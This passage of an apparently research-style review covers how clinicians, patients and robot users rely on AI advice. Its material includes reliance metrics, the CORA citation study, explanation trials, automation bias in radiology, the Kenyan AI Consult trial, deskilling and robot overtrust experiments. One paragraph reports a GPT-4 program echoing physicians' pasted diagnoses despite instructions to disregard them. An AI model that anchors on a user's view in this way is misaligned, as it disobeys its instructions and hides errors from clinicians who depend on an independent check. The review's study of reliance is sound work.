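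Whether the specification should tell physicians to copy the program depends partly on whether all errors are equally bad. A hospital might consider it worse for a program to lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis than for a physician to miss a chance to correct a wrong one. Given these counts, the physicians' behaviour is preferable to copying if the first kind of error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as the second.

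It also depends on CORA staying as accurate as it was in the study. If its accuracy fell below about 76% and the physicians still responded to right and wrong advice as they did then, they would be more accurate than if they copied its advice. Such a fall is plausible, because the chest X-ray models described earlier lost half their predictive performance at other hospitals. RSR is evidence of how much protection the clinician would provide in that case. A useful requirement would therefore set minimum values for team accuracy, RAIR and RSR, and specify that the program's accuracy alone be reported beside them.

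RSR takes many decisions to measure because it uses only the cases where the person is right and the program is wrong. With 48 such cases, the 95% interval ran from 51% to 78%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 350 cases, or about 5,400 decisions at the rate in this study, and more if each physician's decisions resemble one another. Better models make these cases rarer because they make fewer errors. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, for example, CORA answered 93% of its benchmark questions correctly. Researchers can add errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they made half of the advice wrong, but people who see that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

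### Comparing people with a rational user

Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with a rational user who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They define over-reliance as a higher probability than the rational user's, so accepting one wrong answer is not in itself over-reliance.

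The framework uses four scores:

- The **rational baseline** is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. For CORA it is 87.5%.
- The **rational benchmark** is what the rational user would score by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the rational user's score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as real people did.
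- **Behavioural performance** is what people actually scored.

The reliance loss is the gap between the rational and mis-reliant benchmarks, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and actual performance, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the rational benchmark and the baseline to put results from different experiments on the same scale.

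CORA's counts can illustrate the split. In 219 decisions, exactly one of the physician and CORA was right. A user who always knew which one would get all 219 right. The physicians followed CORA in 127 of them, assuming that those who gave up a right answer took CORA's wrong one. An ideal user limited to following CORA 127 times would do so only when it was right, and would keep their own right answer in the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, getting 175 right. The physicians got 141. They therefore lost 44 right answers by following CORA too rarely and 34 by following it in the wrong cases. No real information would allow such perfect choices, so the calculation overstates what the physicians could have achieved.

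The two losses have different remedies. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused little of the loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases, so warning people to trust it less would have done little good.

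Their analysis of another experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained little from the participants' judgment. Specification writers should check that the person can improve on the AI's decisions before requiring the team to outperform the AI.

### When a citation looks convincing

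The physicians' response to CORA's advice varied greatly with whether they thought a cited passage supported it.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

This is only an association, because the researchers did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing citations; the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to agree may have judged the passage generously. A question with a tempting wrong option could also lead to both a plausible citation and a change of mind. The percentages for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions. To test whether apparent support causes people to defer to the advice, Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the correctness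 of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

The physicians had some reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a citation that looked supportive, so the citations would not have warned a physician about almost half of the errors.

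A rational user with no other information would have followed CORA even when its citations were unconvincing. In the 75 decisions where no citation seemed supportive and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right 50 times. To do better than always copying CORA, the physicians would have had to combine the citations with other information, such as how sure they were of their own answer.

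### Do explanations expose errors?

Randomized experiments can test explanations more rigorously. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see them without.

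Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they used a standard model with explanations, and fell 11.3 points when the model was deliberately biased. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not prevent this harm, even though the bias was visible in them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore accurately show what a model responds to without protecting the reader from the model's bias.

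Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested different forms of written explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The three kinds were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

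The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis. Some of this advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where the correctness of both was the same in every format, though this also removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group.

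Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch errors. Radiologists did follow wrong advice less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, where they followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. But the reasoning made almost no difference compared with a bare diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis.

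Experiments outside medicine show a similar pattern. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews and, for half of the participants, highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations that highlight important features with ones that give examples, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests explanations in ordinary language.

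| Experiment | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues: highlighted words | RAIR rose from 30% to 39% | RSR was 72% without and 69% with them, no significant difference |
| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*: examples | RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher than with highlighted features | RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation |
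| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*: ordinary language | Overall appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice | People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, no significant difference |

Explanations in these experiments mostly helped people accept correct advice, which is valuable when a person doesn't know enough to recognise a good answer. Participants in the hotel study were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they had little knowledge to help them spot a bad explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of such research, reports that explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance and have sometimes made reliance less appropriate.

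### The cost of checking

A person may accept a wrong answer because finding the error doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this trade-off and, according to Raees and Papangelis, found that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer matters a great deal to them. For example, they will check an email to their boss more carefully than a label on a tweet.

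In a simple model, checking is worthwhile when

q × d × B > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, B the benefit of correcting it and c the cost of the check. CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. If a physician's check catches half of the errors, she needs 16 checks to catch one. At two minutes each, that takes 32 minutes. An explanation that reduces a check to 15 seconds brings it down to four minutes. If the program were wrong only 2% of the time, catching an error would take 100 checks, so physicians have less reason to check a better program even though its remaining errors can still harm patients.

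An explanation therefore helps most when it points to something the person can verify quickly. The home robot might tell its user that they haven't taken their evening tablets. The explanation "the Thursday compartment is still full" takes a few seconds to confirm, while a description of how the robot's sensors reached the conclusion would be of little use.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance, and highlighted features, examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. Their classification rests on only a few studies of each method and does not include effect sizes.

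Forcing people to think also can't make up for misleading evidence. Every physician in the CORA study went through two forcing steps, answering first and then rating each citation, but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

### What an agent should have to show

These results suggest several requirements that developers could test with users before release. The thresholds would depend on how much harm an error can do.

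- **Citations must establish the answer.** The agent should separate passages that prove its answer from ones that only concern the same disease or drug. Testers would show readers a set of known wrong answers and limit the share with a citation that most readers consider supportive. For CORA that share was 46%.
- **The agent must report weak evidence.** CORA's search judged its own evidence sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 benchmark questions, and the physicians saw questions only from this group. A deployed system would have to tell its users when a question falls into the other group, and testers would have to include such questions.
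- **A list of options must not make a wrong answer more persuasive.** Testers would compare how often people accept a wrong first suggestion with and without the rest of the list.
- **People must be able to check the explanation in the time they have.** Testers would plant errors and record how many people find them and how long they take.
- **Explanations must not reduce RSR by more than a stated margin.** Testing this requires randomly assigning people to see the advice with or without explanations. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a harmful effect.

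Chanda and colleagues also suggest requiring an explicit check before a physician revises an answer. Requiring it for every revision could also reduce good corrections. In the CORA study, physicians already declined to adopt more correct answers (61) than they wrongly gave up (17). A check that appears only when the agent's evidence is weak would be a better candidate.

### Measuring change over months of use

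All of these experiments were short, whereas a clinician may use the same program for years. She may come to accept its answers without reading them, grow tired of its alerts, or learn where it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that researchers compare four groups of clinicians in the sixth month of a trial:

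| Group | Accuracy in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never had the program | 72% |
| Use it for the first time in month 6 | 84% |
| Have used it since month 1 | 80% |
| Used it for five months, then lost access | 69% |

- The **immediate effect** compares first-time users with those who never had the program: 84 − 72 = +12 points.
- The **habituation effect** compares long-term with first-time users: 80 − 84 = −4 points.
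- The **global effect** compares long-term users with those who never had it: 80 − 72 = +8 points, the sum of the first two.
- The **skilling effect** compares clinicians who have just lost the program with those who never had it: 69 − 72 = −3 points.

A conventional trial would measure the eight-point benefit but not the decline or the loss of unaided ability. A negative skilling effect indicates deskilling, and a positive one would mean that clinicians had learned from the program. The habituation effect doesn't show why performance declined, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews. Comparing RAIR and RSR between first-time and long-term users would also help identify the cause. RSR would fall if clinicians had become too accepting, and RAIR would fall if they had begun to ignore the program.

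Many trials randomize, for each patient, whether the clinician sees the program's advice. The clinician's unaided decisions then come after weeks of exposure to the program, so they no longer show how she would have decided if she had never used it. Wang and Baiocchi show that the resulting estimates of the program's effect are biased if clinicians develop automation bias, alert fatigue or better-calibrated reliance.

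Their alternative, the stepped double wedge, assigns some clinicians to use the program throughout and some never to use it. The rest either start or stop using it at different times. A trial with six periods has 12 such groups, so it needs at least 12 clinicians, and many more for a precise result. Researchers who want only the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by comparing clinicians who always have the program with those who never do.

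The method also assumes that the program stays the same throughout the trial and that clinicians don't influence one another. Neither is guaranteed in a hospital, where colleagues discuss the program and its supplier may replace the model halfway through. A specification could require the supplier to keep the old version available until the trial ends, and to repeat at least the comparison of RAIR and RSR when the new version arrives.

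## What clinicians and patients do with AI advice

Most of the evidence that clinicians follow wrong AI advice comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the source, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

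Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, without images, and chose what to do next. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in half of the versions.

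| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

These drops overstate the harm that wrong suggestions do, because neither study measured how people read without AI. Part of each drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Dratsch's team acknowledged this limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The mammography readers also faced wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, with no patient at risk, so the figures are weak evidence of how often wrong suggestions mislead readers in a clinic.

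*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison, since its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience helped in all three studies, but the most experienced mammography readers still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was misleading.

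An AI program can also mislead people by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors.

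### Does training help?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half.

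Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group. It therefore can't show that training doesn't work, since untrained physicians might have done much worse. It does show that a hospital can't treat a course certificate as proof that its staff will catch errors.

Sánchez also describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice, which a label saying "generated by AI" wouldn't remove.

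### Errors that people would have made anyway

When a clinician gives the same wrong answer as the program, the clinician may have copied it, or a hard case may have misled both. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, could distinguish these explanations because eight pathologists read the same 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the program's prediction and once without.

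The program's prediction was wrong for only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, which made 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the program. The other 12 readings went from right to wrong, and a few of those may be chance, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

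The 81 cases still matter because the program confirmed the pathologist's mistake, whereas a second reader who disagreed might have prompted the pathologist to look again. The trial can't show how often that second look would have happened.

In the same results, more errors came from not following correct predictions than from following wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the program to 91.7% with it, which leaves about 437 wrong diagnoses among the assisted readings. The program's prediction was wrong in 94 of these. In the other 340 or so, the program showed the correct diagnosis but the pathologist gave a different one. The figures imply a RAIR of about 60% and an RSR of at most 68%, close to those in the CORA study, although the RSR is based on fewer than 40 readings.

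Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used another way to allow for errors that physicians would share with the AI even without seeing its advice. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who couldn't.

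Only the 17-point difference could be an effect of the advice, and it was not statistically significant. Reporting the 57% alone would make the problem look more than three times as large.

Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The unaided physicians had no reference works or search engine, however, so the comparison overstates the assistant's benefit. The benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases, and physicians did 7.7 points worse with the assistant on the easiest ones. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because the researchers defined difficulty by how unaided physicians had done in the same study. A case that happened to go badly without the assistant would be classed as hard and would also seem to improve a lot with it.

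### Alerts that clinicians did not follow

The largest test in live care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of the patients there, often without a physician to consult. AI Consult, a program that ran on GPT-4o, checked their notes in the background during each visit. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one offered advice the officer could open or ignore, and a red alert covered the screen until the officer acknowledged it.

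Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI program and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

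The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with both a useful reduction and no benefit. An odds ratio below 1 favours the program, which seems to contradict the raw percentages. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the program's group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients went. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but that figure comes from the statistical model. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the program.

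A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the program's outputs from red alerts.

| Panel's finding | Number of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
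| Officer's decision justified | 284 |
| Officer's decision not justified | 716 |

Even if all 195 officers who fully followed the advice were wrong to do so, the panel must have judged at least 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified. This is large-scale under-reliance, even though nobody could overlook the alerts.

The trial didn't ask officers at the time why they held back from acting on the advice. "Safe and appropriate" is a lower standard than "worth acting on", and one clinical officer told NPR that she found the advice helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. The panel also worked from records, which may not show that a patient couldn't pay for a test or refused it. Red alerts were also frequent. In an earlier study at the same clinics, the program's first response was red in 35% to 45% of visits. At that rate, an officer who sees five or six patients an hour would be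 interrupted about twice an hour.

### Better notes without better outcomes

That earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), was by a team mainly from Penda Health and OpenAI. It covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the program. The later trial added no such incentives.

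The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Reviewers in the trial also rated the notes of officers with the program higher, with odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. Patients in the earlier study also did not clearly benefit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

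A better plan prevents a treatment failure only if the original plan contains an error that would have harmed the patient within two weeks, the program flags it, the officer acts, and the patient follows the new plan. Suppose that 2% of patients fail treatment and that a correctable error causes half of those failures. If the program flags 60% of these errors and officers act on half of the flags, the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. Under the trial's assumptions about power and clustering, detecting that drop would take about 95,000 patients. The researchers had planned for a drop from 2% to 1%. One of them told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

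AI advice can also improve notes more than it improves care. The program let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so a reviewer may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's wording. The trial measured only small differences in what officers did. They prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the program, compared with 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the program and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the language model cost.

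The trial can't rule out a benefit that takes longer than two weeks to appear. Penda's clinics already audited their care regularly, so a weaker clinic might gain more. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o did, but that alone wouldn't change an officer's habit of closing the alert.

### Who answers first

Physicians may also have ignored good advice in an early trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation.

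Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused those cases with a version of GPT-4 that followed a fixed procedure. The program and the physician each produced a list of diagnoses. The program then described where the two lists agreed and differed, and criticised each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to see the program's analysis either before or after giving their own.

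| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Program's opinion second | 82% |
| Program's opinion first | 85% |
| Program alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the program alone, apparently the median.) Scores did not differ significantly between the two orders overall, but physicians who saw the program's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

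Everett and colleagues credit the procedure for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. This explanation is plausible but not established, since physicians were not randomly assigned to the plain or the structured version, and the later participants knew the technology better (8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). The later study also had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received the second opinion, so their improvement includes whatever they would have gained by thinking again. After seeing the program's analysis, they improved their main decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

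The AI program's answers can shift too. In the second-opinion group, physicians pasted their own answers into the program along with the case, though it had instructions to disregard them when forming its own view. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the program's list in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers first, and in 3% when it had worked from the case alone. For recommended next steps, overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The team added this small analysis afterwards, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

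The program's agreement is then only weak evidence that the physician is right. In an invented example, a physician is right 75% of the time and a program 85%, independently of each other, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in five. If they agree, their shared answer is right 99% of the time. If the program instead repeats the physician's answer in 45% of cases, they agree in 80% of cases rather than 65%, but a shared answer is right only 86% of the time, because the program now endorses more of the physician's errors, where a second opinion matters most.

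Showing the program's result first avoids this, but risks leading the physician to adopt the program's errors, as in the mammography experiment. A designer can avoid both problems by having the program analyse the case without access to the physician's answer and keeping its result hidden until the physician has committed to an answer.

### Patients as users

Clinicians have the training to judge some of the advice they get. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied people without that training. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult.

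On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified these in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group. Participants often left important symptoms out of their messages and didn't always use the model's correct suggestions.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. But a higher score on medical questions wouldn't by itself solve the problem of users never mentioning the decisive symptom. The researchers also found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people, which is direct evidence for the earlier doubt about using language models as stand-ins for a care robot's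 users.

A home robot's correct answer to a well-phrased question is weak evidence that it is safe, because its user may say "I feel a bit off" and not mention that they took their tablets twice.

### Loss of unaided skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. According to Sánchez, they compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one potentially precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

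The endoscopists may have come to depend on the highlighting. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. If staff tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, for instance, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths. The result held after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only correct for differences the researchers recorded. Seasonal changes or a heavier workload could also have contributed. In the terms of the four-group trial described earlier, the study estimates the skilling effect but lacks the group that never had the program.

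Nobody appears to have confirmed or refuted the finding yet. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after routine use of AI. Only one person selected the studies, so the review may have missed some.

Korom and colleagues found a hint of the opposite effect in Kenya. Over the course of their study, the share of visits in which AI Consult first responded with red fell from 45% to 35%, and they suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors. But the clinicians still had the program, and may partly have learned which omissions in the notes triggered a red response. Researchers would have to observe them without the program to find out what they had retained.

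Even a real loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If endoscopists gain 9 points when the system is on and lose 6 when it is off, the overall detection rate falls only if the system is off for more than 60% of examinations. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different hospitals and the gain might shrink as endoscopists get used to the system. It also averages over patients, and those examined while the system is off bear the whole loss.

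### Requirements these results support

The anchoring result leads to the most precise requirement. If A(x, h) is the program's answer to case x when the clinician's opinion is h, then for every case and any two opinions h and h′:

A(x, h) = A(x, h′)

The clinician's opinion must not affect the program's first answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the opinion still affected a language model's answer even when the model had instructions to ignore it. Withholding the opinion until the program has stored its answer guarantees this independence, and engineers can verify it from the flow of data without examining the model. The program should still receive facts that the clinician has observed, such as a heart murmur, so the interface has to keep findings separate from conclusions.

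For serious alerts, a specification could require that every alert receives a response before the visit ends:

G (visit closed → every red alert acted on or declined with a reason)

Requiring clinicians to give a reason when they don't follow a red alert would show whether they are ignoring good advice or the program is giving advice that nobody can use. At two alerts an hour, clinicians could start clicking through this step without thinking, so the specification should also cap the rate of red alerts. The requirement must never delay urgent treatment. Clinicians in the Kenyan studies only had to acknowledge a red alert, so those studies can't show whether having to give a reason would make clinicians follow good advice more often.

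Tests that give people wrong advice need a comparison group that doesn't see it, so that the developer can separate the errors the program caused from those people would have made anyway. In the pathology trial, people would have made 81 of the 93 errors anyway. The tests should also include findings that the program fails to mark, and should involve the least experienced people who will use it. Tests of advice for patients should recruit members of the public and have them describe the problem in their own words.

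A supplier should also claim only the result it has measured. The Kenyan evidence supports "improves the diagnosis and treatment plan in the record" but not "improves patients' health". A hospital that needs evidence for the second claim has to pay for a much larger trial or wait for pooled results.

The colonoscopy study is too weak to justify restricting a useful program, but it does justify checking whether endoscopists get worse at working without it. A hospital could schedule some unaided examinations throughout the year and track the adenoma detection rate. To detect a fall from 28% to 22% reliably, it would need about 800 unaided examinations before introducing the program and 800 afterwards. Few endoscopists could perform that many alone, so hospitals would have to pool their data, and they would have to start collecting it before they introduce the program.

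## How people rely on robots

A clinician can usually take a minute to compare a program's advice with the scan, but someone following a robot along a corridor or leaning on its arm to stand up has less time to check. Two well-known experiments tested whether people still follow a robot's instructions after watching it fail.

### Following a robot that has failed

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a guide robot lead each of 26 participants to a meeting room. Half of them saw it perform badly on the way. In one case, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the participant read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then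 pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had come in by, and all 26 participants followed it.

Only 13 of the volunteers had seen the robot fail, and although all 13 followed it, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. Most of the volunteers were students. Following the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the back exit was a real exit and someone who saw smoke could reasonably suppose the robot knew where the fire was.

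Follow-up studies are better evidence of over-reliance, though they included only 16 of the project's 42 volunteers. Some participants followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in, though not all of them went towards the room.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had 40 people visit a house where a companion robot worked either correctly or with obvious faults. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant pot. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made no substantial difference to whether they complied. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference,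 such as a drop in compliance from 90% to 50%.

The kind of request mattered, particularly whether its effects could be undone. For example, a person can retrieve letters from a bin but not juice poured into soil. A specification can therefore require the home robot to ask for confirmation before any irreversible step, however much the user appears to trust it.

### When people refuse

In earlier simulations, by contrast, Robinette's group found that people often reported less trust in a robot after it performed poorly. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) had people recruited online navigate two timed mazes, with the choice of a robot guide before each one. After a poor performance, 53% reported less trust, and in a simulated emergency 50% did.

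*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger could explain the contrast, because frightened people may hand responsibility to the robot. This is plausible, although nobody in the smoke experiment was in real danger either. Simulation can't be the whole explanation, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that exit choices and trust corresponded closely between matched evacuations in virtual reality and in a physical building.

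Whether people rely on a robot also depends on the alternatives available. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in earlier simulations often followed a crowd instead of the robot. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which a humanoid robot indicated a hidden brick while an equally valuable one lay in plain view. People chose the hidden brick over the certain one in only about 30% of cases, and some may have done so just to be polite to the robot.

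These results show that a bad first impression doesn't reliably stop people from following a robot, though they don't support a general claim that people obey robots. The same applies to health advice at home. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a family healthcare robot that contradicted what participants remembered. Many were still likely to follow it when they suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. A user who remembers skipping the evening tablets might therefore accept the robot's record that they took them.

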